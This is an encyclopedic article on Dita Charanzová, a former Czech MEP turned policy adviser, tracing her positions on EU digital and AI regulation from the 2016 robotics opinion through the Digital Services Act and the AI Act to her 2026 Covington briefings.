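# Dita Charanzová on innovation and regulation in EU digital and AI policy

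## Charanzová's career and the EU rules she worked on

Dita Charanzová is a Czech policy adviser and former politician who sat in the European Parliament from 2014 to 2024, the last five years as one of its vice-presidents. She worked mainly on consumer law, trade and the EU's rules for digital technology. A recurring question in that work was how far the EU could regulate digital technology without holding back its own companies. She argued that EU law should set principles and leave companies room to innovate, but she also helped write detailed, binding rules and defended them.

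She began her career in trade diplomacy, with eight years in the Czech diplomatic service. She spent four of them at the permanent representation to the EU, which negotiates for the Czech government in Brussels. In 2009 the Czech Republic held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, where national ministers vote on EU laws, and she chaired the Council's Trade Policy Committee, according to Covington (2026), the law firm she has since joined.

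Charanzová entered the European Parliament in July 2014 on the list of ANO, a Czech movement she broke with in 2023. She sat with the liberal group, which was called ALDE until 2019 and has been called Renew Europe since. She did most of her legislative work on the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO). She was a vice-chair of IMCO from 2017 to 2019 and then the liberals' coordinator there, a post she still held when she spoke at the Council of Europe's *World Forum for Democracy 2023* (2023). From 2020 to 2022 she was also a substitute on Parliament's special committee on artificial intelligence, which studied the subject and made recommendations but could not amend laws.

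The vice-presidency, which she held from July 2019, is the most prestigious of these titles but probably the least important for legislation. Parliament has fourteen vice-presidents. They sit with the President in the Bureau, which handles the institution's administration and finances, according to the European Parliament's *Handbook on the Ordinary Legislative Procedure* (2020). Charanzová's portfolio covered cybersecurity and relations with national parliaments and the Americas. She influenced the text of digital laws through her committee work.

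### How an EU law passes, and who shapes it

Normally, only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose an EU law. Parliament and the Council may ask for a proposal, but the Commission can refuse if it gives reasons. Parliament and the Council then examine each proposal in parallel, and it becomes law only if both approve the same text.

The procedure allows up to three readings. The first has no deadline, and Parliament decides by a simple majority of the votes cast. At second reading, Parliament and the Council each have three months, or four with an extension, and Parliament needs an absolute majority of all its members, currently 361 of 720, to change or reject the Council's position. If the two still disagree, a conciliation committee tries to negotiate a joint text. This last stage is now rare, and no law needed it between 2019 and 2024, according to the European Parliament's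 guide *The Ordinary Legislative Procedure*.

Most laws pass at first reading because negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission have already agreed on a compromise in closed meetings called trilogues. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025), 89% of proposals were adopted at first reading in 2014–2019 and 86% in 2019–2024, the two terms in which Charanzová served. Each institution must still formally approve the deal (Council of the EU, *Ordinary legislative procedure*). But a member who wants to change a law does best to take part in the negotiations before that vote, and four roles in Parliament determine who can.

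Charanzová was her political group's coordinator in IMCO for a full five-year term. A coordinator is a group's lead member in a committee. Coordinators meet in private, and the committee may let them decide which group receives which report, what hearings to hold and what studies to order. The role gives them more power over who writes a law than over its content.

Charanzová was rapporteur for the Web Accessibility Directive of 2016, which obliges public bodies to make their websites and apps usable for people with disabilities, and for the General Product Safety Regulation of 2023, which covers consumer products, including those sold on online marketplaces. A rapporteur is nominated by the political group that receives the report, drafts Parliament's amendments to the Commission's proposal and leads Parliament's negotiating team. Any member of Parliament can table amendments in committee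 if one of the committee's members or substitutes co-signs them, and the committee then adopts its report by simple majority. The draft report is therefore a better guide to a rapporteur's own preferences than the adopted report, which carries the rapporteur's name but reflects the majority's choices, or the final law, which also reflects the Council's demands.

Each of the other groups may appoint a shadow rapporteur. Shadows meet the rapporteur to merge rival amendments into compromises that a majority can support, and they have the right to join the trilogue team. In earlier years, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service, the team did not have to include them or report back to the committee. Charanzová was the liberals' shadow on the Digital Services Act (DSA), the 2022 law on the duties of online intermediaries and platforms.

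An opinion committee has less leverage. It sends amendments within its own field to the lead committee, which can reject them, and it cannot table them again in plenary. Its position improves if Parliament makes it an "associated" committee. The lead committee must then accept, without a vote, amendments on matters that belong exclusively to the associated committee. On shared matters, the associated committee can take rejected amendments to plenary. An opinion committee's rapporteur may also attend the trilogues by informal agreement.

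Charanzová drafted IMCO's opinion on the European Electronic Communications Code, the 2018 telecoms reform. She successfully pressed for a cap on the price of calls from one EU country to another, and for a duty on governments to set up emergency warnings by mobile phone. A cap on retail prices is one of the most direct ways EU law intervenes in a market. That makes it an odd measure for a politician who asked for rules that leave companies free to innovate, unless operators were simply overcharging, as many consumer advocates thought.

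### The AI Act's four levels of risk

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets duties for AI systems and models according to their risk. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, according to the European Parliament's *EU AI Act*, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. IMCO and the civil liberties committee jointly led Parliament's work on it, and each named a rapporteur: the Italian social democrat Brando Benifei and the Romanian liberal Dragoș Tudorache. Charanzová took part as a coordinator in IMCO and did not draft Parliament's position on the Act.

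The Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence* presents the risk levels as a pyramid. At the top are practices the law bans because it considers their risk unacceptable, such as social scoring, which means rating people by their behavior or character in ways that lead to unfair treatment. The Council also lists facial recognition here, but the Act forbids only some uses of it, such as building a database by scraping faces from the internet, and lets the police use others under conditions.

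The next level is high-risk systems, which a company may put on the market only if they meet set requirements. The European Commission says these include data governance, documentation, transparency, human oversight and robustness. Software that ranks job applicants or decides on loans is high-risk, as are many medical devices. For limited-risk systems such as chatbots, the main duty is to tell users that they are dealing with a machine or that a machine made the content. Spam filters and AI in video games are in the lowest level, for which the Act sets no rules.

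The risk level depends mostly on how a model is used. The same model can fall in the lowest level when it animates a game character and in the high-risk level when an employer uses it to reject applicants. The Act also sets separate duties for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, with heavier duties for the most capable ones.

These duties start on different dates, some of which the EU has since moved. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment to the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The main high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. Under the new timetable in CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*, a company that sells hiring software has until 2 December 2027 to comply, and a maker of toys or lifts with high-risk AI inside has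 until 2 August 2028. The amendment also added prohibitions, including one on "nudifier" apps, which produce fake nude images of real people. These took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS.

### Proportionality, better regulation and sandboxes

Three terms come up whenever EU politicians argue about innovation, and each has a narrower meaning than everyday usage suggests.

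Under the EU law principle of proportionality, a measure may not go beyond what its aim requires. Suppose the aim is to keep people from mistaking a chatbot for a human. If an on-screen notice worked as well as licensing every chatbot, requiring licences would be disproportionate, because they would cost developers much more. Governments, EU institutions and in some cases companies can ask the EU's Court of Justice to annul a law that breaches the principle. But the principle doesn't settle what the aim should be, so two politicians can both support proportionality and still disagree about a rule because one wants to prevent nearly all harm and the other only the worst of it.

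Better regulation is the Commission's programme of consultation, impact assessment and review of laws, meant to avoid needless burdens. Before proposing a major law, the Commission is supposed to consult the people it would affect and estimate what each option would cost. In 2016 Parliament and the Council joined the Commission in an Agreement on Better Law-Making, which covers impact assessments, public consultation and simplification. If a parliamentary committee wants to extend a safety duty to small online shops, it can order its own assessment of that amendment before voting, as Parliament tells its members, but it doesn't have to. The Commission's assessment covers its original proposal, so a duty that Parliament adds later may become law without an estimate of its cost.

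A regulatory sandbox is a scheme in which a company develops or tests a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. For instance, a start-up with software that looks for tumors in X-rays could find out which of the AI Act's requirements the software fails before selling it. If the company follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it avoids administrative fines under the Act, though it remains liable for any damage it causes. The EU is late in setting up these sandboxes. The law firm CMS reports that the Digital Omnibus gave member states until 2 August 2027 to set up their national AI sandboxes. The amendment also allows the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, to open one for the whole EU.

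### Advising companies since 2025

Charanzová left Parliament in July 2024. On 31 January 2025 DGA Group (2025) announced that she had joined its Brussels office as a senior adviser. DGA is a consultancy that companies hire to deal with and influence governments and regulators. LobbyFacts' *DGA Group Europe SA*, which draws on the EU's register of lobbyists, lists the equivalent of about 66 full-time lobbyists for 2023. By 2026 the firm had 87 public affairs consultants in Brussels, according to its entry in Best in Brussels' trade directory, *Leading Mid-to-Large Consultancies 2026/27* (2026).

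In May 2026 the law firm Covington & Burling announced that she had joined its EU public policy practice, again as a senior adviser in Brussels. She works on policy, not as a lawyer. The practice has six full-time public policy lawyers and nine senior advisers. In Best in Brussels (2026), the firm names Microsoft and Cisco among its key clients.

Both firms are paid to advise companies affected by EU rules, including the digital rules that Charanzová helped to make. Neither announcement lists the clients she works for. Her employment is a reason to read her statements since January 2025 with some care. It has no bearing on what she argued as a member of Parliament unless she already had such a job in mind, and there is no evidence that she did.

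DGA Group describes her as a champion of innovation who balances it with regulation, but its announcement quotes two of its executives and not her. Covington quotes her as hoping to help "clients keen to invest and innovate in Europe", which fits her earlier theme, but she takes no position there on any particular law. Outside the two firms, she sits on the board of CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and is vice-president of the Aspen Institute Central Europe.

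It is unclear whether she holds both advisory posts. Her profile on DGA Group's website, *Dita Charanzová*, still listed her in November 2025. Covington's announcement six months later does not mention DGA, and neither she nor either firm is known to have said that she has left DGA. It is safe to say only that she has worked for Covington since May 2026 at the latest.

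## Her case for rules that leave room for innovation

Charanzová argued that EU laws should set goals and let companies work out how to reach them, and that the heaviest duties should fall on the few companies able to do the most harm. She did not argue that the EU should regulate less across the board. For a company that sells across borders, one EU law can be lighter than the two dozen national laws it replaces, and she usually wanted the EU law. She made this case in pieces between 2016 and 2023, mostly in short speeches, press statements and amendments. Part of the reasoning appears only in committee texts that other members also shaped.

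### The robotics opinion of 2016

In 2016 Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee was writing a report on civil law rules for robots, mainly on who pays when a robot causes damage. Charanzová was rapporteur for the opinion that IMCO sent it, *Stellungnahme zu zivilrechtlichen Regelungen im Bereich Robotik* (2016). IMCO adopted the opinion on 11 October by 35 votes to 1, with 1 abstention. The wording is therefore IMCO's, and the large majority suggests that no big group disliked much of it.

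IMCO's main worry was that contradictory national rules would slow the technology down. Some member states had begun to write their own laws, especially for self-driving cars and civilian drones. The committee asked for a single EU rulebook that would balance the interests of users and companies and avoid overregulation. It wanted robots to need testing, certification and approval in only one member state, with the others recognizing the result.

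In a hypothetical example, a small firm makes a robot that carries laundry in care homes. It expects to sell 40 in each of five countries and earn €900 on each robot before approval costs. Each approval costs €40,000. If every country requires its own, the firm pays €200,000 to earn €180,000. Selling in fewer countries doesn't help, because the firm earns only €36,000 in each, less than the cost of approval. If one approval is valid in all five, the firm pays €40,000 and keeps €140,000. A large manufacturer that sells 4,000 robots in each country earns €18 million before approval costs, so the extra €160,000 for separate approvals would hardly affect it. Separate approvals therefore protect large firms from small competitors, even if no government intends that.

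The example leaves out the risk that, if the one authority that tests the robot is careless, a faulty machine reaches care homes in all five countries. IMCO saw this problem and wanted strong market surveillance alongside the single approval, with each member state able to order recalls and punish violations. EU law already worked roughly this way for most machinery, so the committee was largely defending an existing principle against new national rules.

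It also called for the EU to make common standards for robotics and AI a priority, to promote innovation and protect consumers. A standard is a technical specification, such as how hard a robot arm may press against a person before it must stop. In EU product law, legislators typically write the general requirement that a machine be safe, and standards bodies, in which industry has a large part, set the specific limits. Engineers can then revise those limits without waiting for a new law. This is probably the best practical model for what Charanzová later said about principles and the private sector, though she did not draw the connection herself.

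IMCO thought the law on insurance for self-driving cars might not need to change, because existing arrangements between operators, manufacturers and insurers had coped with new technologies before. That is plausible for car crashes, where an insurer can pay the victim first and argue with the manufacturer afterwards, but less convincing for robots that nobody has to insure. The Legal Affairs Committee, which looked at robots in general, was more pessimistic. It wrote in the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) that traditional liability rules would not suffice when a robot makes its own decisions, because they would not identify who should pay.

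In its opinion, IMCO called for product safety and consumer protection rules for both household and industrial robots. It wanted any measure on robotics to address civil liability, data protection, cybersecurity and ethics, and it wanted developers to build in privacy and security from the start. It also called for people with robotic prostheses to have lasting access to maintenance and software updates, which could be costly for companies that would rather discontinue old models.

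The Legal Affairs Committee copied the passage on approval in a single member state almost word for word, along with the call for measures to help small firms. But it also added ideas that IMCO had not proposed. It asked the Commission to consider a register of advanced robots and an EU agency for robotics and AI, and it wanted advanced robots to have a "black box" that records their decisions.

### Principles and the private sector

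In February 2020 the Commission published a white paper on AI, a consultation document that prepared the way for the AI Act. Charanzová, the liberals' IMCO coordinator, welcomed it. "We must not let regulation stand in the way of innovation and research," she said in Renew Europe's press release *Shaping Europe's digital future*. She added that regulation must set out the principles of where Europe wants to go, "but it is the private sector that will take us there".

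The statement is only a few sentences long and she gave no example, but chatbot rules can illustrate the point. A law can require that people know when they are talking to a machine, or it can prescribe the wording, size and position of the notice. The more detailed law goes out of date as soon as people start talking to chatbots by phone. Under the more general one, a developer can use a spoken announcement, and a competitor may find a better way to tell people.

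A serious objection is that principles can be expensive for the very companies she wanted to help. A small developer can check the size of a notice in a minute, but it may need a lawyer to tell whether the notice is "clear" enough, and it may still get it wrong. Large companies can handle that uncertainty more easily. Common standards are one answer if they arrive on time, and IMCO had asked for them in 2016. Charanzová did not mention them in February 2020 or say who should decide whether a company has complied with a principle.

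Charanzová said that the EU's current directives and laws had worked, and that she could welcome the Commission's plans because they would update the e-commerce system without destroying it. She spent much of the year defending that system.

### Platform liability and the Digital Services Act

The e-Commerce Directive of 2000 protects companies that host other people's posts or listings. A host is liable for illegal material only if it knows about the material and fails to act, and governments may not require it to monitor everything its users upload. The Commission was preparing to update these rules through the DSA, and Parliament wanted to influence the proposal before it came out.

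Charanzová worked on several EU texts on digital policy. In May 2020 she tabled amendments to an IMCO opinion on the DSA and fundamental rights. Parltrack, a site that compiles Parliament's records, lists nine under her name on its page *Activities of Dita CHARANZOVÁ related to 2020/2022(INI)*, but doesn't show whether anyone else signed them. In one, she asked the EU to maintain and strengthen limited liability and to keep the ban on general monitoring, both to protect free expression and because small companies had grown under these protections.

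Another set out her case for small firms in more detail. Small companies have less capacity to moderate content than large ones. If a law aimed at global platforms gives a small forum the same duties, the forum can't hire enough people to read every post, so it turns to automatic filters, which often remove legal content too. The duties may also keep new firms out of the market, leaving users with fewer alternatives to the large platforms.

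She wanted the DSA to leave out harmful content that is legal. Under one amendment, the law would neither regulate nor define such content, on the grounds that some religious or political content might be considered harmful without being illegal. Yet she also asked for a well-defined procedure for reporting and removing illegal content, and for further rules on digital advertising to prevent manipulation and discrimination. Both would be binding, and the advertising rules would affect the main source of income of several large platforms.

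Charanzová was also the liberals' shadow rapporteur on IMCO's main report about the coming DSA, and Parltrack's *Activities of Dita CHARANZOVÁ related to 2020/2018(INL)* lists 128 amendments to it under her name. According to Renew Europe's *Digital Services Act* (2020), when the committee was about to adopt the report in September 2020, she was pleased that it kept its focus on "the large systemic operators and online marketplaces" and limited intervention to where it would have the most impact, "while leaving the majority alone". She gave consumer protection as a reason for including marketplaces. Renew Europe itself added that platforms should be able to do more than the legal minimum against illegal content without losing their protection from liability.

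Parliament debated the report on 19 October 2020 together with two others on the DSA and three on AI. Charanzová spoke for IMCO, having written its opinion on one of the other DSA reports, which dealt with commercial and civil law. In an amendment to that opinion, listed in Parltrack's *Activities of Dita CHARANZOVÁ related to 2020/2019(INL)*, she had again warned against fragmentation. In her speech she mostly presented Renew Europe's wishes and did not mention AI.

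Her central claim, recorded in the European Parliament's *Digiteenuste õigusakt ja siseturu toimimise täiustamine* (2020), was that Europeans have the internet they love because the EU set down very basic rules "and then got out of the way", so that start-ups could run free. But she said much had changed in twenty years, and in particular some companies had become giants. She had nothing against firms that millions of people use and trust, but she thought they should play fairly with other companies and accept more social responsibility. She opposed "regulation for the sake of regulation", and she thought that neither artificial barriers to foreign companies nor "false European champions" would produce a strong digital market.

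In Renew Europe's October press release, also titled *Digital Services Act* (2020), she repeated the historical argument and also called for more transparency, without "overregulation and new mandatory filters". Her history is too simple, because it fits the rules on liability much better than EU digital law as a whole. The EU did leave hosting companies fairly free, but it also adopted the General Data Protection Regulation in 2016 and a strict copyright directive in 2019.

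Parliament adopted the IMCO report by 571 votes to 26, with 94 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Digital Services Act*. The final DSA of 2022 kept limited liability and the ban on general monitoring. It placed its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and exempted small firms from many other duties. She got only part of what she wanted on harmful but legal content. The DSA does not define such content, but it requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections, public health and users' well-being, some of which come from legal content.

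### Her amendments to the AI Act

Charanzová approached the AI Act in much the same way. Parltrack's *Activities of Dita CHARANZOVÁ related to 2021/0106(COD)* lists 25 amendments under her name, all dated 13 June 2022. Most concern the recitals, introductory paragraphs that explain a law and guide its interpretation but do not create duties by themselves. In one, she accepted mandatory requirements for high-risk systems and added that these should be "objective-driven, fit to purpose, reasonable and effective", with no undue burdens or costs for companies. In others, she proposed exempting AI developed solely for scientific research and having the Commission consult start-ups and small firms before drawing up technical specifications.

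The most far-reaching amendment dealt with general-purpose AI, such as software that answers questions or recognizes speech. Under the amendment, if one company built a general language model and another turned it into a tool for screening job applicants, the second would count as the provider and carry all the high-risk duties. The first would only have to meet the requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and give the second the information it needed to comply.

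This makes some sense, because only the second company knows how employers will use the tool. But that company may be a start-up with ten employees, and it may be unable to correct a bias that comes from the original model. The amendment could have moved costs from large model developers to the small firms that Charanzová wanted to protect. OpenAI released ChatGPT five months later, and the AI Act as adopted gives the developers of general-purpose models duties of their own.

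Some of her amendments would have made the law stricter. She proposed adding the internet to the critical infrastructure for which AI safety components count as high-risk, and prohibiting AI systems that violate the privacy of online communication. She also signed two rival versions of the same recital on manipulative AI. One covered techniques that companies use with the intention of distorting people's behavior, and the other also covered systems that merely have that effect. Members often sign amendments to support colleagues, so a single one is weak evidence of what she thought. The repeated concern for small firms and costs in her amendments is better evidence because it matches what she said elsewhere.

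### Her defense of the AI Act in June 2023

Charanzová spoke on the AI Act in plenary on 13 June 2023, the day before Parliament voted on its negotiating position. "I do not think AI is a risk, but a chance," she said, according to the European Parliament's *Législation sur l'intelligence artificielle (débat)* (2023). She said AI would help to cure cancer and could help to fight terrorism. She described it as a tool that people can misuse, and compared it to a hammer: she could hit her finger with one, but that was no reason to ban hammers and stop building houses, or to stop developing safer tools. She agreed that people need guidelines to use AI wisely, but said "banning innovation goes far too far". She argued that nobody would have developed electricity, cars or airplanes without taking a risk, and said she wanted AI to develop in Europe.

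This argument works against banning AI, but hardly anyone in the debate wanted to do that. The prohibitions before Parliament concerned particular uses, such as predictive policing and emotion recognition at work. Parliament could ban those and still allow other uses, just as a law against hitting people with hammers still allows people to build houses with them. Her examples can also support the case for regulation. Earlier in the same debate, Alexandra Geese, a German Green, had argued that people can fly safely because there are rules on aviation safety. Charanzová could have accepted that, because early aviation had few rules and regulators learned from accidents which ones it needed. Whether the same approach would work for AI depends on how bad the first accidents are, which she did not discuss.

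She was more positive about the law in remarks to Czech journalists that week. According to CNN Prima News, she said the EU rules set limits and give developers a clear task, so that they feel responsible for what they create. She said the rules were also meant to raise consumers' trust in AI systems.

Her point about trust connects her support for innovation with her support for binding rules. A hospital that can't judge the quality of diagnostic software may buy none, even if some products are good. If the law makes every seller meet the same requirements, the hospital can buy with more confidence, and a careful developer no longer loses business to a cheaper, careless one. Regulation then enlarges the market, but only if the requirements keep out bad products, buyers know that they do, and the gain in sales exceeds the cost of compliance. Charanzová offered no figures on any of this.

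### Sandboxes, proportionality and foreign competition

Charanzová's record contains less on several ideas that usually accompany this argument, such as regulatory sandboxes. It includes two of the June 2022 amendments to the AI Act that deal with sandboxes. One called for member states to give them enough money and staff. The other would have added support for innovation, including sandboxes and "the reduction of regulatory burdens", to the first article of the Act. Several members, including the co-rapporteur Dragoș Tudorache, praised sandboxes in the debate of June 2023, but Charanzová did not mention them. There is no known speech or interview in which she discusses them.

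In the statements found so far, Charanzová used the idea of proportionality but did not invoke it as a legal principle. The closest she came was her May 2020 warning about "disproportionate new obligations" for small firms. None of these statements addresses the Commission's better regulation program, but Parltrack's *491 Plenary speeches of Dita CHARANZOVÁ* lists an intervention in a June 2021 debate on that program and on a target for reducing administrative burdens.

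Charanzová said in February 2020 that Europe should be "a leader in digital platforms and AI", and in 2023 that she wanted AI to develop in Europe. No statement has been found in which she compares EU rules on AI with American or Chinese ones, although politicians who want lighter rules often warn that the United States and China will otherwise pull ahead. Nor has any been found in which she claims that the AI Act would drive companies abroad. In her clearest remark on foreign competition, from October 2020, she opposed artificial barriers and defended foreign companies' access to the European market.

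### The Covington briefings of June 2026

That question came up again on 3 June 2026, when the Commission proposed a package of measures to make the EU less dependent on foreign technology. Within eight days, Charanzová had co-authored two Covington briefings on it. The first, *EU Tech Sovereignty Package* (Pierce, Charanzová and colleagues, 2026), has eight authors and mostly summarizes the proposals. These include a law to support chip production and a Cloud and AI Development Act, which aims to triple the EU's data center capacity in five to seven years.

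The second briefing, published on 11 June on Covington's blog Inside Global Tech, is more critical. It deals with the Cloud and AI Development Act, under which cloud companies that serve the public sector would have to meet one of four levels of "sovereignty". The lowest would require them to keep infrastructure and customer data in the EU. The third would exclude foreign-controlled companies unless the Commission had recognized that their home country met certain conditions, and the fourth would exclude all of them. Public buyers would also have to give bidders credit for contributing to the EU's technology supply chain, apparently up to 15 points out of 120.

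Charanzová and her co-authors expected significant uncertainty for cloud providers until governments decided which services need which level. In the meantime, they wrote, public authorities might put off moving to the cloud. They also worried that member states would apply the levels differently. They viewed the plans for faster data center permits more favorably, since these could save companies time and money.

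The concern about divergent national rules is similar to the one in the 2016 robotics opinion, and the limits on foreign providers look like the barriers she criticized in 2020. But these are joint briefings for Covington's clients, which include the American cloud provider Microsoft, so they do not establish her personal view. No statement on the package in her own name has been found.

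## Her place in Renew Europe and in Czech debates

Most liberals in the European Parliament agreed with Charanzová that AI rules should leave room for innovation, and many of their opponents said they did too. Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg social democrat, was rapporteur for the Legal Affairs Committee's robotics report of January 2017. According to the Parliament's text, her committee wanted legislators to consider the effects of robots "without stifling innovation", and it also wanted a register of advanced robots. Charanzová's position is easier to see by comparing what each politician wanted besides innovation, and what they chose on the few occasions when they had to.

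### What other liberals wanted

Kaja Kallas, an Estonian liberal who later became prime minister and then the EU's foreign policy chief, wrote the industry committee's opinion for the same robotics report. The committee adopted it on 13 October 2016 by 54 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions. It wanted any future law on robotics and AI to provide "legal certainty without stifling innovation". Legal certainty means that companies can tell in advance what the law requires of them, and this is hard to achieve with the broad principles that Charanzová later favored.

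The industry committee paid more attention to what developers need. It wanted data to flow freely, because machine-learning systems learn from it, and warned against new intellectual property rights that could hamper the exchange of expertise. It also worried about foreign takeovers of European robot makers and asked for an industrial strategy to keep jobs and know-how in the EU. IMCO wrote about approval, recalls and consumers. The difference probably reflects the committees' responsibilities more than any disagreement between Kallas and Charanzová.

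In February 2020, shortly before the Commission's white paper on AI, the liberal group Renew Europe published its own position. It wanted the EU to act on investment, data infrastructure, research and common ethical norms, because differing national laws would be an obstacle. It favored legislation "where needed", starting with mandatory measures against practices that could undermine fundamental rights. When Charanzová commented on the white paper later that month, she put innovation and the private sector first.

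Charanzová was not among the four members who spoke for the group's paper. Of the four, Andrus Ansip, a former Estonian prime minister and EU commissioner, held the views closest to hers. He warned that national measures would fragment the single market, and he wanted more data available for training AI. Nicola Beer of Germany called for high European standards as an answer to the United States and China, and Stéphane Séjourné of France spoke of digital sovereignty. As far as is known, Charanzová did not present AI rules as a contest with other powers.

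The fourth was Dragoș Tudorache, who went on to chair the special committee on AI and become co-rapporteur for the AI Act. In 2020 he wanted the EU to set an example for the world through a "staged and differentiated approach to regulation", and to coordinate with like-minded countries in the OECD and the G20. When Parliament adopted its position on the Act in June 2023, he was sure it was the right time to regulate AI because of its profound impact, according to IDnext's *AI Act enters final phase of EU legislative process*. That same week, Charanzová had told the plenary that she saw AI as a chance, not a risk. Their positions are compatible, but as co-rapporteur Tudorache needed the votes of social democrats and Greens, so he had to accept duties in the text that Charanzová was free to criticize.

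Svenja Hahn, a German liberal who was the group's shadow rapporteur in IMCO, sounded most like Charanzová on business. In a 2022 interview with the German internet industry association eco (*The Parliamentary View*), she called overregulation of harmless AI the "biggest killer of innovation". She wanted a narrow framework law with little bureaucracy for start-ups and small firms, and she objected to members who used the AI Act to regulate things that other laws already covered. She criticized the left for wanting to regulate AI down to the smallest detail. She was just as critical of conservatives, whom she accused of "surveillance fantasies" about biometric monitoring in public spaces, a subject on which she and Charanzová disagreed.

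### The dispute over live facial recognition

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a list of wanted or missing people in real time. In June 2023 it was probably the most disputed part of the AI Act in Parliament. Charanzová told Czech journalists in Strasbourg that privacy and security were in conflict on this issue, and that the technology was needed for cases such as child abductions or terrorist threats. CNN Prima News reported that other members, including the Czech Pirates, feared that authoritarian regimes would abuse AI.

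The Pirates, a small party that campaigns for digital rights, welcomed Parliament's decision to ban live facial recognition in public spaces. In European Pirates' *Historic vote* (2023), the Czech member Marcel Kolaja accepted that AI could be an opportunity for growth but said that legislators had to consider the risks as well. The Pirates also wanted to ban automated surveillance of people's behavior, but Parliament rejected this by 306 votes to 277, with 38 abstentions.

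To see what both sides had in mind, suppose a city's cameras scan 200,000 faces a day and the software wrongly matches one in 10,000, producing 20 false alarms a day. During a two-day search for an abducted child, the police can check 40 false alarms, and most people would accept this if it improved the chance of finding the child. If the city leaves the system on all year, it gets 7,300 false alarms, each involving a person who has done nothing wrong. Charanzová's two examples are both emergencies, which suggests that she had limited use in mind, though she did not say what limits she wanted.

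The Pirates' fear is harder to answer with limits. The cameras and software remain after the police have found the child, and a later government could add protesters or journalists to the list. Better software would not help, since it would find the protesters more reliably. Requiring a judge's approval helps only while judges are independent. A government willing to ignore judges might also ignore a ban, but it would have to build the system first.

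Liberals who prefer light rules on business can still disagree about banning live facial recognition by the police, because the users are the police, not businesses. The ban takes a customer away from the companies that make the technology, but it creates no paperwork for a start-up that sells recruitment software. Liberals who want light rules because they distrust state power have good reason to support the ban, and Hahn argued along these lines. Those who want light rules because they think new technology usually does more good than harm have some reason to oppose it. Charanzová's argument seems closer to this second view, but she had also shown concern for privacy a year earlier, when she proposed banning AI that violates the privacy of online communication.

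The final AI Act is closer to her position than to Parliament's. It generally prohibits the police from using live facial recognition in public spaces, but lets member states allow it for a few purposes, including searching for abducted people and preventing a terrorist attack. The police normally need prior approval from a court or an independent authority. The Commission had proposed similar exceptions in 2021 and national governments had supported them, so there is no reason to credit Charanzová with the result.

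### How she voted on the AI Act

Charanzová abstained when IMCO and the civil liberties committee voted on their joint text on 11 May 2023. The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2023) records 83 votes in favor, 7 against and 12 abstentions. Ansip and the Danish liberal Morten Løkkegaard also abstained, while the other 14 liberals who took part, including Tudorache and Hahn, voted in favor. Of the other Czech members, Kolaja and the Christian Democrat Tomáš Zdechovský supported the text and the Communist Kateřina Konečná opposed it.

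Her abstention was awkward because she was the liberals' coordinator in IMCO and a member of her own group had co-written the text. The text banned live facial recognition outright, so her abstention fits what she told journalists a month later. But the vote covered the whole law, which by then also placed duties on the developers of general-purpose models, and she had proposed lighter duties. She may have objected to the ban, the duties or something else, and she is not known to have explained her vote. She spoke favorably of the AI Act in June 2023, a month after declining to vote for it.

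The plenary adopted Parliament's position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position*. HowTheyVote.eu's *Amendments* (2023) shows that members voted separately on several changes to Article 5, which lists prohibited practices. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported that they left the committees' version unchanged. It is unclear how Charanzová voted on facial recognition or on the text as a whole.

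Her vote on the final law in March 2024 is also unconfirmed. HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act* records 523 votes in favor, 46 against and 49 abstentions. The liberals voted 80 in favor and 2 against, with 7 abstentions. Support was much lower among Czech members, at 55% (11 in favor, 5 against and 4 abstentions), compared with 85% in Parliament as a whole. With only 20 Czech votes, a few individuals make a large difference to that percentage, but doubts about the AI Act were clearly not unusual among Czech politicians.

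### Her break with ANO

About a week after the June 2023 vote, Charanzová announced that she would not stand for ANO in the 2024 European election, citing the movement's conservative and nationalist direction. She had led its list in 2019 without being a party member. She stayed with the liberals. Until May 2023 she had been a vice-president of ALDE, the European party to which ANO then belonged.

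ANO itself left both ALDE and Renew Europe on 21 June 2024, shortly after winning seven seats in the election. Its leader, Andrej Babiš, said that ANO could not carry out its program within the group. Brussels Signal's *Blow for EU liberals as Czech party leaves Parliament group* (2024) reports that he cited illegal migration, the ban on new combustion-engine cars, the EU's climate program and Czech sovereignty. Valérie Hayer, the group's French leader, replied that the "divorce" was long overdue and that ANO had chosen a populist path, Eunews reported. The exit reduced the group to 174 members. ANO soon co-founded another group, Patriots for Europe, with Viktor Orbán's Fidesz and the Austrian Freedom Party.

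Digital policy does not appear to have played a part in either decision. Charanzová did not give it as a reason, and neither did Babiš in his statements on leaving. In its 2024 election program, ANO called for the EU to return to free markets, innovation and advanced technology, which she could easily have supported. There may be an indirect connection, because ANO also opposed giving Brussels more powers, while Charanzová usually wanted one EU law in place of many national ones. A nationalist party would probably have found that hard to accept eventually, but she is not known to have made this point.

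Another prominent Czech liberal, Věra Jourová, left ANO toward the end of her term as a vice-president of the Commission. According to Radio Prague International's *Outgoing Vice-President of the European Commission Věra Jourová leaving ANO*, she said membership was incompatible with her plans for an academic career and made no complaint about the party's direction, and Babiš called the parting amicable.

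### Czech policy on the AI Act

Czech governments of different parties have asked for much the same from the AI Act as Charanzová did. The Czech Republic held the Council's rotating presidency in the second half of 2022 and brokered the national governments' common position, which they adopted that December. The position narrowed the definition of AI to exclude ordinary software. It also excluded systems from the high-risk level if their output was only a minor factor in a decision, so a program that ranks job applicants would still be high-risk, while one that merely puts their documents in order might not be. It left the details for general-purpose AI to a later Commission decision.

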